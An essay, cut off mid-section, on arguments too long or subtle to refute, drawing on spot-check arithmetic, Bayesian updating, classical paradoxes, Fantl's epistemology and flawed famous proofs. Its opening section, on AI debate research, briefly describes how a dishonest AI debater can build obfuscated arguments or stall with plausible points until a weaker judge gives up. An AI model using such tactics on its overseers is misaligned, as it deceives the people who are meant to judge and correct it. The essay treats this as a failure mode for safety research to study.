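# Human precedents for arguments too complex to refute

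## What makes an argument impossible to refute

In 1991 the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof of a theorem connecting higher-dimensional algebra with the study of shapes. Seven years later Carlos Simpson showed in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that the theorem was false, but he could not say which step of the proof was wrong. Amar Hadzihasanovic found the crucial sentence in the proof and gave a counterexample to it in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020).

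Arguments like this one turn up in mathematics, finance, lawsuits, software and ordinary conversation. They support a false or doubtful conclusion, and the people who must judge them cannot locate the flaw with the time and money they have. Locating a flaw means naming the step that fails and showing why. Simpson knew only that some step failed. Whether an argument is impossible to refute therefore depends on who is judging it and how much time and money they can spend. A mathematician may need only ten minutes to find the flaw in a page of algebra that a jury could not refute, and an audit that would settle a quarrel is no use if it costs more than the sum in dispute.

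The question has become pressing because of AI debate, a supervision method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, usually human, decides. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) explain how a dishonest debater in earlier versions of the method can, with little computation, make an argument that forces an honest debater into a search too large to finish. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists such arguments as the main way the method could fail.

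### Five situations

A judge can lack a usable refutation for at least five reasons.

- Nobody can find the flaw. A dinner guest writes out a trick proof that 1 = 0, and no one at the table can name the bad line.
- Each flaw is easy to find, but there are too many. A relative makes thirty wrong claims over one meal, and each would take ten minutes with a reference book to settle.
- The author withholds the steps. A garage tells a customer that the engine needs replacing and will not show the test results.
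- The author planted the flaw, which means putting the defect in deliberately and making it look innocent. A club treasurer enters the same taxi fare twice, ready to call it a typing slip.
- Someone has named the flaw and the author denies it. A homeowner shows a builder that his estimate counts one wall twice, and he replies that she does not know how to read an estimate.

Real cases mix these, but distinguishing them is useful because the remedies differ. A cleverer guest might find the flaw in the trick proof. Being cleverer would not help the garage customer, who needs the test results, or the homeowner, who has already found the error and needs someone with the authority to settle her dispute with the builder.

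In any of the five except the planted flaw, the author may or may not know that something is wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky didn't know. In his lecture *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky recalled that they had considered a criticism like Simpson's and convinced each other that it did not apply, and that he stayed sure of the result until the autumn of 2013. Honest error of this sort is common. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a count in which unintentional errors accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. An honest author will usually help with the search once doubts arise, though his sincerity also makes him a persuasive defender. An author who knows where the flaw lies can steer readers away from it. Between these two is an author who knows that his conclusion is false but can't find the bad step in his own argument, a case that matters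 for AI debate.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Readers seldom check all of a long argument. Voevodsky came to think that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they already accept.

Suppose that an argument has n steps and exactly one is wrong. A reader examines k of them, and on meeting the wrong one notices the error with probability d. The chance that the wrong step is among those examined is k/n, so the chance of catching it is

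kd/n.

With 500 steps, 50 examined and d = 0.6, the chance of catching the error is 50 × 0.6 / 500 = 0.06, or 6%. Reading all 500 steps raises it only to 60%, because the reader still misses four in ten of the errors they examine. Adding readers raises the chance slowly. If each reader independently checks 50 random steps, twelve readers are needed to bring the chance that at least one catches the error just above 50%.

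The formula assumes that readers choose which steps to check independently of where the error is. But an experienced reader checks the suspicious steps first and does better than k/n. If someone planted the error, it is probably where readers skim, and they do worse. The formula also assumes that the error is inside a single step. A reader who checks steps one at a time can miss a mismatch between two steps that are each fine alone.

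A value of 0.6 for d is high for refereeing, in which experts chosen by a journal check a paper before publication. *Keep calm and carry on*, a discussion of the failings of academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. More than 400 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a smaller test in 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. A detection rate of about 0.3 would cut the 6% in the example to 3%. The comparison is loose, since these were medical papers and the 0.3 already counts errors missed because reviewers skimmed.

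All this assumes that the argument contains an error, which is reasonable if the argument is long. Ord and colleagues note that hospital staff give the wrong dose in roughly 1–2% of administrations, and judge that people estimating risks plausibly make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) applies the same rate to proofs. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not.

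Taken literally, that would make most advanced mathematics unbelievable. Viteri and DeDeo argue that it does not, because proofs are seldom single chains. A proof usually returns to the same claims by several routes, and one route can hold when another breaks. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a chain of 500 steps fails about 39% of the time. Two independent lines of 250 steps, either of which would be enough, both fail only about 5% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo mapped forty-eight computer-assisted proofs and four human works, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They found networks in which a reader could reach near-certainty despite doubts about every step. However, their model describes how confidence forms in false conclusions as well as true ones.

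### When an argument survives scrutiny

Competent people sometimes search an argument and find nothing wrong. How far that should move them depends on how often a false argument of the same kind would have come through the same search. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability of the conclusion before anyone saw the argument, and q the chance that an argument of this kind for a false conclusion would look flawless. If a true conclusion always comes with an argument that looks flawless, the revised probability is

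p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If a conclusion starts at a probability of 1%, and q, the chance that a bad argument passes, is 20%, the revised probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20), or about 4.8%, so the conclusion is still very probably false. If q is 1%, the same formula gives about 50%. Only q differs between the two cases, since the argument and its critics' failure to refute it are the same in both.

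The spot check gives a value for q. A reader with a 6% chance of catching the error will miss it in 94% of single-error arguments, so finding no error raises the probability that the conclusion is true from 1% to only about 1.06%, however long the reader spent on the fifty steps.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, reaches a similar position without the numbers. He calls a counterargument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent real time on it, found each step compelling and failed to find an error. Examples include trick proofs that 1 = 0 and the old paradoxes purporting to show that nothing moves. He holds that such an argument should shake a belief least when it would be unsurprising for a misleading one to look just as good, for example when it depends on statistics the listener never learned. Scott Alexander, in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*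 (2019), describes the extreme case, where q is 100%. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and each convinced him. He concluded that in this field his being convinced was no evidence, and that he should keep the view he would have held without reading any of it.

The calculation simplifies in several ways. Sound arguments often contain small slips, and if only half of them looked flawless, the 4.8% would fall to about 2.5%. Authors also choose which arguments to present, and someone who tries a hundred and shows only the best-looking one raises q without the reader knowing. The value of q is rarely known anyway. The best guide to it is a track record, such as how many earlier arguments of the same type looked good for years and then turned out to be wrong.

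The formula also ties the conclusion to the argument, as if a false conclusion never had a sound argument and a true one never had a bad one. Ord and colleagues pull the two apart, for the case of a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. One in a thousand may be too low an estimate for that possibility. Ord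 and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals get, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Refining the same argument cannot remove this part of the risk estimate, but a separate argument that does not share its weaknesses can reduce it.

### Judging without the faulty step

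An outside check tests an argument's conclusion with evidence that does not depend on the argument's own steps. If a treasurer's twenty-page reconciliation concludes that the cash box holds $900, anyone can open the box and count. Simpson's result was an outside check, but Voevodsky recalled that because Simpson had not shown where the proof failed, it was unclear whether the mistake was in the original paper or in the counterexample. When an outside check conflicts with an argument, either could be wrong, and people will tend to doubt the one they did not write. Finding a flaw in an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason, just as the box may hold $900 even if the treasurer added wrongly.

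To apply the proves-too-much test, you show that an argument's reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says that you cannot be an atheist because no one can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning you could not disbelieve in Bigfoot either. The test works quickly even on arguments whose premises would take years to untangle, but it does not locate the flaw. Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things that a person using the test may be alleging: that a premise is false, that the form of the argument is invalid, or merely that the premises give less support than they seem to. A defender can also deny that the two arguments are parallel, and that question may be as hard to settle as the original argument.

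Cost asymmetry is the difference in effort between making a claim and refuting it. "The council has overspent in eight of the last ten years" takes five seconds to say, but checking it means finding ten sets of accounts. This difference can decide a timed debate because, as Alexander points out, a speaker only needs an argument that the opponent cannot disprove in the three minutes allowed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the same tactic. In its model, a dishonest debater keeps producing plausible points that take many rounds to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

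The burden of proof determines which side loses when time or money runs out before a dispute is resolved. If a landlord and a tenant disagree about who scratched a floor and neither has photographs, the tenant gets the deposit back when the landlord must prove the damage, and the landlord keeps it when the tenant must prove that the scratch was already there. In both cases, it remains unknown who scratched the floor. The rule matters a great deal when an argument is too long to check, because a critic who must find the flaw or concede will lose to anyone who can write faster than the critic can read. Putting the burden on the author removes that advantage, but it also means rejecting some true conclusions whose authors could not make them checkable.

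## Paradoxes, and when an argument may be rejected unrefuted

Readers of a paradox can see at once that something is wrong but cannot say what, whereas the first readers of Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof had no particular reason to doubt the theorem. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury defines a paradox as an unacceptable conclusion that seems to follow, by acceptable reasoning, from acceptable premises. Anyone who meets one ought to give up a premise, fault the reasoning or accept the conclusion. Most people do none of these and keep their earlier beliefs, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they are entitled to do so.

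### Achilles and the tortoise

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one. In his argument, Achilles gives a tortoise a head start and then chases it. Zeno's words are lost, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno’s Paradoxes* reconstructs the argument from his opponents' reports.

1. To catch the tortoise, Achilles must first reach the point where it started.
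2. By the time he gets there, the tortoise has crawled a little further.
3. The same holds from each new point, so he must reach infinitely many points before he catches it.
4. Nobody can reach infinitely many points in a finite time.
5. So Achilles never catches the tortoise.

Chasing a real tortoise shows, independently of Zeno's argument, that the conclusion is false, but it does not show where the argument goes wrong. Saying that Achilles should aim further ahead does not help either, because wherever he aims, he still has to pass through every one of Zeno's points.

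The first three steps are true, so the fourth is suspect. Suppose Achilles runs at 10 meters a second and the tortoise crawls at 1, with a head start of 90 meters. Achilles needs 9 seconds to reach the tortoise's starting point, then 0.9 seconds to cover the 9 meters it has crawled, then 0.09 seconds, and so on. The running totals of 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on never pass 10 but come as close to it as anyone likes, which is what mathematicians now mean by saying that an infinite series adds up to 10. Achilles catches the tortoise after 10 seconds, 100 meters from where he began. Zeno was wrong if he believed step 4 because he thought that infinitely many times or distances must add up to an infinite total.

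Nobody knows whether that was his reason. He may have thought that a run needs a last stage, or that nobody can finish an infinite series of tasks, and the theory of limits does not obviously settle the question about tasks. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that is on for half a minute, off for a quarter, on for an eighth, and so on. At the end of the minute it ought to be either on or off, yet an "off" follows every "on" and vice versa. Thomson concluded that no one can complete infinitely many tasks. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description fixes the lamp's state at every moment before the minute is up but not at the end, so the lamp could then be either on or off without contradiction. Philosophers still argue about whether Achilles performs infinitely many tasks, and a minority deny that a line made of points describes real motion.

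For some 1,500 years, nearly all scholars accepted a different answer, which came from Aristotle. He held that the path does not already contain infinitely many points for Achilles to get through. Someone analyzing the run can keep marking more points, but at any time will have marked only finitely many. Most mathematicians and philosophers now think Aristotle was wrong about where the error lies. People were therefore right to reject Zeno's conclusion both before anyone had diagnosed the mistake and while they relied on a diagnosis that later scholars abandoned.

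### The heap

The sorites, whose name comes from the Greek word for "heap", is usually credited to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out roughly as follows.

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
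- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million grains do not.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The reasoning applies a single rule 999,999 times, concluding B from "A" and "if A then B". The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then one grain makes a heap.

Timothy Williamson and other "epistemicists" reply that one of the "if" premises is false. They hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that we can never find out which number, because our grasp of vague words is only approximate. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but it requires believing that the habits of English speakers fix a precise boundary that no English speaker could discover.

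Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, think that our use of "heap" leaves its boundary open. We could make the word precise by drawing a line at 50 grains, or 51, or 300. Wherever we draw it, one of the premises is false, so it is true that some premise is false. But which premise is false depends on where we draw the line, so we can't truly say of any particular premise that it is the false one. Critics find it hard to see how "some premise is false" can then be true.

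Degree theorists deny that every sentence is either true or false. On their view, "this is a heap" might be 0.6 true, and each "if" premise is slightly less than completely true. Whether they fault the premises or the reasoning depends on how they define a valid argument. Critics ask what could make 0.6 the right figure rather than 0.61. Contextualists say that the boundary shifts with our attention, so it never lies between the two piles we are comparing. This would explain why every premise looks true when we examine it. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler accepted that there are no heaps. To be consistent, they must deny that a million grains make a heap, because otherwise the reverse argument would prove that one grain does.

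None of these theories is generally accepted. Epistemicists hold that one particular step fails but that no one can ever know which, while supervaluationists hold that there is no particular step to name. If either view is right, it would be unreasonable to require people to name the faulty step or stop believing in heaps.

### Arguing back from the conclusion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and skeptic of the second or third century AD, thought that demand unreasonable in general. In the second book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he compares misleading arguments to conjuring tricks, where the audience knows that the conjuror is deceiving them even if they do not know how. He advises us to reject an argument that leads to an absurdity, just as a traveler leaves a road when he sees that it ends at a precipice.

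He also thought that people who know the subject are better than logicians at finding the mistake. His example is the argument that patients should have wine and a varied diet when their illness abates, and every illness abates before the third day, so patients should have wine before the third day. A doctor can see that "abates" means the decline of the whole illness in the first premise and the easing of a single bout in the second.

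Sextus's advice works only when everyone agrees that the conclusion is absurd. When people dispute the conclusion, a critic can try the proves-too-much test, which looks for an absurd conclusion that the same reasoning would support. In the 1070s the monk Anselm, later archbishop of Canterbury, argued that God exists. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought, and said that even someone who denies God's existence has this idea in mind. But existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind, so if God existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, which contradicts the definition. Another monk, Gaunilo, replied with the example of an island more excellent than all other lands. We understand the description, and an island that exists is more excellent than one that does not, so by Anselm's reasoning the island must exist.

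The comparison with the island doesn't show which of Anselm's steps is wrong. Elsewhere in the same reply, Gaunilo did attack one step, denying that understanding the words is enough to have God in mind in the sense Anselm needs. Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to "that than which nothing greater can be thought". Later defenders added that "the greatest possible island" makes no sense, since any island could have one more palm tree. Philosophers still disagree about whether the two arguments are parallel, and those who reject Anselm's disagree about which step is wrong.

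The English philosopher G. E. Moore applied Sextus's idea to skeptical arguments that we cannot know anything about the world outside our minds. He was surer that he had a hand than of any premise a skeptic might use. Fantl recounts that Moore suspected one premise in particular, that induction and analogy never give certain knowledge, but did not much care whether it was the false one. If A and B together imply C, we can reason forward from A and B to C, or backward from the falsity of C to the falsity of A or B. Moore started from whatever he was surest of, which here meant reasoning backward.

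If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. Anyone who makes this reversal must therefore have doubts about the separate premises that add up to at least their doubt about the conclusion. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the conclusion of an argument with three premises is false. They must give at least one premise a 33% chance or more of being false, and it is fair to ask which. The heap has a million premises, so a one-in-a-million doubt about each is enough, and no one could notice so small a doubt, let alone defend it. Someone who rejects a short argument in this way should therefore have some idea which premise is wrong, but someone who rejects a very long one need not.

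The reversal is just as easy for people who are sure of something false. Someone certain that the earth is flat can take every argument for a round earth as proof that one of its premises is wrong.

### Fantl's case for dismissal

John Stuart Mill held that someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side should suspend judgment. Fantl disagrees, at least about people who know they are right. His argument is about controversial propositions on which the person has no special training.

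1. For any such proposition that you know, an apparently flawless argument against it could easily exist. Clever people want to refute it, and they may use methods that you cannot evaluate.
2. If your evidence is good enough for knowledge even though such an argument could easily exist, it is sometimes still good enough when you meet one.
3. People do know some controversial propositions.
4. So knowledge sometimes survives an argument in which you can find no flaw.

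Fantl supports the second premise with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Gamgee sees trouble at home in a magic mirror and wants to turn back, but the elf Galadriel points out that he already knew there might well be trouble. The third premise is the easiest to resist. Fantl defends it mainly by arguing that nothing in principle limits how good a layperson's evidence can be, and that even the philosophers who think disagreement should lower our confidence try to avoid suspending judgment on everything controversial.

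It follows, oddly, that ignorance can protect a belief. A reader who knows no statistics can dismiss a statistical argument that looks flawless, for the reason given in the previous section, while a statistician who finds no flaw in it has more reason to worry. Fantl argues that the same reasoning need not count against the reader's own grounds for the belief, because these can be of a different kind. A person who cannot assess climate data can still assess the testimony of climate scientists, and can keep relying on it when a dissenter produces a technical argument.

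Fantl considers a case where this seems to go wrong. A surgeon has told you that a bone in your wrist is broken. You then notice your X-ray on the company doctor's desk, with a note saying that no fracture is visible. You cannot read X-rays, but it would be foolish to book the operation as if you had not seen the note. Fantl agrees that you no longer know the bone is broken, because if it were broken, you would not have expected to come across evidence like this. If you had been certain that the company doctor would produce something to make you doubt the surgeon, whether or not the bone was broken, you could have ignored the note.

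The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objects to giving amateurs this advantage, because an amateur can reason that an expert who found the argument flawless should become less confident, and can then do the same. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, answers that the amateur could just as well presume that an expert would find the mistake. He concedes that amateurs who learn that an expert looked and found nothing may lose their knowledge. This is a large concession in practice, because amateurs can usually find out what experts have made of an argument more easily than whether it is sound, and those who don't check are guessing what experts would find.

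Ballantyne also points out that amateurs lack the training that would make their sense of what is obvious reliable. Fantl replies that laypeople often have better support than that sense, as when they know that the earth goes around the sun. But he admits that he offers no general method for telling when you know something. People who wrongly think they know something will use his principle to protect their errors. He compares the principle to the rule that it is safe to fire an empty gun, which is true but can still get someone killed if the shooter is wrong about the gun being empty.

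### Evidence that has not arrived yet

A puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke shows how much a permission like Fantl's might allow. In the version Gilbert Harman published in 1973, I know that Tom stole a book. If he did, any evidence that he did not is misleading. I should disregard evidence I know to be misleading. So I should disregard any future evidence in Tom's favor, which is plainly unfair to him.

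Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a witness says that Tom was in another city that day, I may no longer know that he stole the book, and then I no longer know that the witness's evidence is misleading. This solution works only once I have heard the witness, so it does not help with someone who keeps the knowledge by refusing to listen to any evidence against it.

Fantl accepts the unwelcome conclusion in some cases, depending on whether contrary evidence was to be expected, as in the X-ray case. An alibi for Tom would be surprising if he were guilty, but another pamphlet against vaccination would be expected whether or not vaccines are safe.

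In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander rejects some arguments without knowing that they are wrong, because he cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe an animal or a person that stops trying after repeated failures. Alexander stopped trusting his own judgment of arguments about ancient history after each side convinced him in turn. He limits this policy to fields he knows little about and where persuasive bad arguments are common, and elsewhere he still follows his own reasoning. But the policy leaves him with whatever he believed before, even if he got that belief from a poor source.

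Experts may need some of the same distrust. In *The Unfortunate Consequences of Progress in Philosophy*, Frances looks at topics that recent work has transformed, including vagueness, the source of the heap paradox. He reports that most ordinary articles from before the change had serious flaws that almost no one at the time could have found. A typical flaw is a premise with two meanings, which is obviously true in one sense but supports the conclusion only in the other. He expects philosophers to find similar flaws in most of today's articles within about fifty years. His evidence is his own reading of old journals, not a systematic count. But he thinks articles that only point out a particular flaw in someone else's argument have a good chance of being right.

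However, a bad track record can be used to dismiss too much. Fantl considers a rule of dismissing any argument that resembles discredited ones. He would like to use it against arguments for racist conclusions, but worries that it would also undermine science, because many scientific theories that once looked convincing turned out to be false.

### When dismissal was wrong

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Paradoxes* mentions that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine distinguished "falsidical" paradoxes, which contain a hidden mistake, from "veridical" ones, whose surprising conclusions are true. Anyone who dismisses arguments without refuting them will therefore sometimes dismiss a surprising truth.

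A two-premise argument shows that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The first premise is that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. The second is that doubling pairs every whole number with an even one: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6. The conclusion conflicts with the principle that a whole is always greater than any of its parts, which seems about as certain as anything could be. Galileo noticed in 1638 that the whole numbers pair off with their squares, and concluded that "equal" and "greater" do not apply to infinite collections. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars refused to accept completed infinities until Bernard Bolzano and Georg Cantor took on the burden of proof in the nineteenth century. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Henri Poincaré, two of the greatest mathematicians of their time, were among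 those who defended the older view. Mathematicians now accept the pairing argument and apply the principle about wholes and parts only to finite collections.

Someone who used Moore's reversal here would have gone wrong, but they would have had a warning from the arithmetic of doubts, because with only two premises they would have had to doubt one of them seriously. The pairing leaves no room for doubt, so they would have had to question the definition of "same number", and then ask why they were so sure that a whole is greater than its parts. All their experience of this came from finite collections, such as baskets of apples, whereas our confidence that runners overtake tortoises comes from seeing runners overtake slower things. The new theory also had support that did not depend on intuitions about infinity, because it helped put calculus on a firm footing, and physicists had been using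 calculus successfully for two centuries.

Scientists have made the same kind of mistake about physical facts. In the eighteenth century many scholars dismissed reports that stones fell from the sky. After villagers at Lucé in France saw one fall in 1768, a committee that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary rock. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate, and his report convinced most doubters.

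Fantl's principle would not have protected the scholars, because he excludes beliefs that rest only on a lack of evidence to the contrary. If you think that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has ever found one, you have to change your mind when you see one. The scholars' disbelief rested largely on the lack of any known source of stones in the sky, and the villagers' testimony was a kind of evidence the scholars were competent to judge. The lightning theory should not have reassured them much either. Fantl points out that people tend to find flaws even in sound arguments against their beliefs, so finding a flaw is sometimes weak evidence that the argument is bad.

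He also says that people can go on believing in motion without studying Zeno's arguments, unless studying them is their job. A shopkeeper in Paris could reasonably have ignored the rumors about stones and waited to hear what the investigators found. If everyone qualified to investigate had done the same, the mistake would have lasted longer.

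## Long mathematical proofs whose errors escaped the referees

Mathematicians also rely on a few qualified people to investigate an argument so that everyone else doesn't have to. When someone submits a proof to a journal, the editor usually sends it to one to three unpaid referees. A referee asks whether the theorem is plausible, whether it agrees with known results and simple examples, and how the author got past whatever stopped earlier attempts. The referee then closely reads the lemmas, or intermediate results, that the rest of the proof depends on. Few referees check every line of a long paper, and the author remains responsible for its correctness.

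Referees who work this way are good at catching false theorems and proofs that contain no new idea. They are more likely to miss one bad step in a sensible proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem agrees with every known example.

### Kempe's color swaps

In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be colored with four colors so that countries sharing a border have different colors. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Sipka reconstructs the argument in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbors. Kempe removed one such country, X, colored the smaller map that remained, and put X back. If the neighbors of X used only three colors, X could have the fourth. If they used all four, he had to free one for X.

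He did this by swapping two colors in part of the map. He started from a blue country and collected every blue or green country reachable from it without entering any other color. He then swapped blue and green throughout this region. Every country bordering the region was red or yellow, so the new coloring was still legal.

This works when X has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If the red and green neighbors lie in different red-green regions, swapping the two colors in one region gives both neighbors the same color. If they lie in the same region, a chain of red and green countries joins them and, together with X, forms a closed ring that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. The blue and yellow neighbors must then lie in different blue-yellow regions, so Kempe could swap the colors in one of those.

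For a country with five neighbors, he sometimes needed two swaps. The table describes a nine-country map, smaller than Heawood's, where the two swaps interfere with each other. X is in the middle, and A to E form a ring around it in clockwise order. Q lies outside A and B and reaches C, P lies outside A and E and reaches D, and R surrounds everything.

| Country | Borders | Color | After both swaps |
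|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C, D, E | none yet | blue |
| A | X, B, E, P, Q | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, Q | blue | green |
| C | X, B, D, Q, R | yellow | yellow |
| D | X, C, E, P, R | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, P | blue | yellow |
| P | A, D, E, Q, R | yellow | blue |
| Q | A, B, C, P, R | green | blue |
| R | C, D, P, Q | red | red |

A red-yellow chain runs from A through P and R to C and cuts B off from D and E. B's blue-green region therefore contains only B and Q, and swapping its colors turns B green and Q blue. A red-green chain runs from A through Q and R to D and cuts E off from B and C. E's blue-yellow region contains only E and P, and swapping its colors turns E yellow and P blue. Either swap is legal by itself. Making both removes blue from around X, but it also leaves P and Q, which share a border, both blue.

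Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Once Q is blue, it links E's blue-yellow region to C, so the swap that turns E yellow also turns C blue. In the opposite order, the swap that turns B green also turns D blue. Like Heawood's map, this map refutes Kempe's method but not his theorem, because four colors are still enough for it: blue for X and P, red for A and C, green for D and Q, and yellow for B, E and R.

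Sipka suggests two reasons why nobody noticed the error. Kempe wrote almost entirely in prose, and most of his sixteen diagrams only illustrated definitions, so readers never saw the method at work on a complicated map. A reader who checked the two swaps separately would also have found nothing wrong with either. Trying the theorem on real maps would not have revealed the error, because the theorem is true.

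Heawood used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colors always suffice. *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) explains that with five colors available, X has no color left only if its five neighbors all have different colors, and a single swap then frees one. Neither Kempe nor anyone else at the time could repair the proof for four colors.

### Dulac and the vanishing term

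Henri Dulac's theorem is about a particle moving in a plane. A formula gives every point an arrow, and the particle follows the arrows. Some paths close into loops. A loop is called a limit cycle if no other loops lie right next to it, so that nearby paths spiral toward it or away from it. In 1923 Dulac published a proof that there are only finitely many limit cycles when the formula is built from polynomials.

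Yeung (2024), in *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"*, retraces Dulac's argument. Infinitely many limit cycles would have to accumulate somewhere, and the difficult case is when they accumulate at a circuit made of resting points and the paths that join them. A particle that starts at a small distance x from the circuit is at a distance f(x) after one trip around, and its path is a loop exactly when f(x) = x. Dulac worked out a series for f in terms of x and log x. If the series is anything other than x, its largest extra term makes f(x) differ from x for all small x, so there are no loops nearby. If the series is just x, Dulac concluded that f(x) is exactly x, which would make every nearby path a loop and none a limit cycle.

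He had no right to that last conclusion. The quantity e^(−1/x) shrinks so fast as x approaches zero that it is eventually smaller than any power of x. At x = 0.01 it is already below x²⁰, and a series in powers of x cannot register it. Consider

f(x) = x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x).

The series for f is just x, but f(x) equals x infinitely often as x approaches zero, at 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. Dulac had not ruled out that a polynomial formula could produce such an f, and a formula that did would have infinitely many limit cycles.

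According to *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in Dulac's proof while lecturing on the problem in 1981, fifty-eight years after Dulac published it. Ilyashenko and Jean Écalle independently published replacement proofs in 1991 and 1992, both much longer than the original.

Both men used finer expansions that can include terms like e^(−1/x). In 2021 Ilyashenko told a conference at the Fields Institute in Toronto that his proof had a flaw. He had changed coordinates to simplify f, which can turn real numbers into complex ones. Complex numbers are neither positive nor negative, so the largest term of a complex expansion does not show whether f(x) lies above or below x. After his conversion back to real numbers, the expansion is no longer guaranteed to determine f.

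Yeung had set out in 2020 to make Ilyashenko's proof easier to read. He considered only cases where the coordinates stay real, and found another mistake even there. Ilyashenko's argument that the expansion has a largest term depends on an algebraic claim to which Yeung gives an explicit counterexample. Ilyashenko sent him comments on the paper and said he was working on a new method for part of the problem.

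Nobody has found an error in Écalle's proof, but Yeung says mathematicians have not absorbed it. He finds it hard to believe that no one has extracted a detailed version, given how much work people have put into the problem. He also thinks having two proofs did harm, because people stopped working on the question and gave too little attention to partial results. Two independent proofs are much safer than one if people check both, but here each may have made checking the other seem less urgent.

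Some mathematicians now avoid relying on the theorem. *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentions the possible gap and says its own results do not depend on finiteness. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 160-page proof of a stronger theorem, that one finite limit holds for all formulas of a given polynomial degree. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that this proof does not use Écalle's or Ilyashenko's result, and that the computer-checked part is a companion theorem about a special case.

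### A false theorem and no faulty step

Unlike Heawood and Ilyashenko, Simpson could not show which step failed when he refuted Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem that a certain kind of algebra can capture any shape. His counterexample was an ordinary sphere, whose shape that algebra cannot fully capture.

In principle, a counterexample leads to the faulty step. If the theorem is false for the sphere, some line of the proof must be false for it too, because true lines would give a true conclusion. But a critic can only test lines that are definite enough, and may have to supply pages of missing detail to work out what a line means for the sphere. Someone also has to want to do this, but Kapranov and Voevodsky thought they had already answered the objection, and everyone else could simply stop using the theorem.

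Voevodsky blamed the long delay partly on his and Kapranov's reputations. Both were well known by 1998, and although other researchers no longer used the result, none of them challenged the two men about it. Those researchers were right to act on the counterexample without waiting for someone to locate the error, but a student who found the paper in a library would not have known about their doubts. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list for Voevodsky now includes a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

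### Wiles's gap and the missing case

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The editor divided the manuscript among six referees, and one of them, Nick Katz, spent the summer checking his part line by line and emailing Wiles whenever he did not follow something. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but he could not answer one about a step that was supposed to put an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object, because the method he had used did not give that limit.

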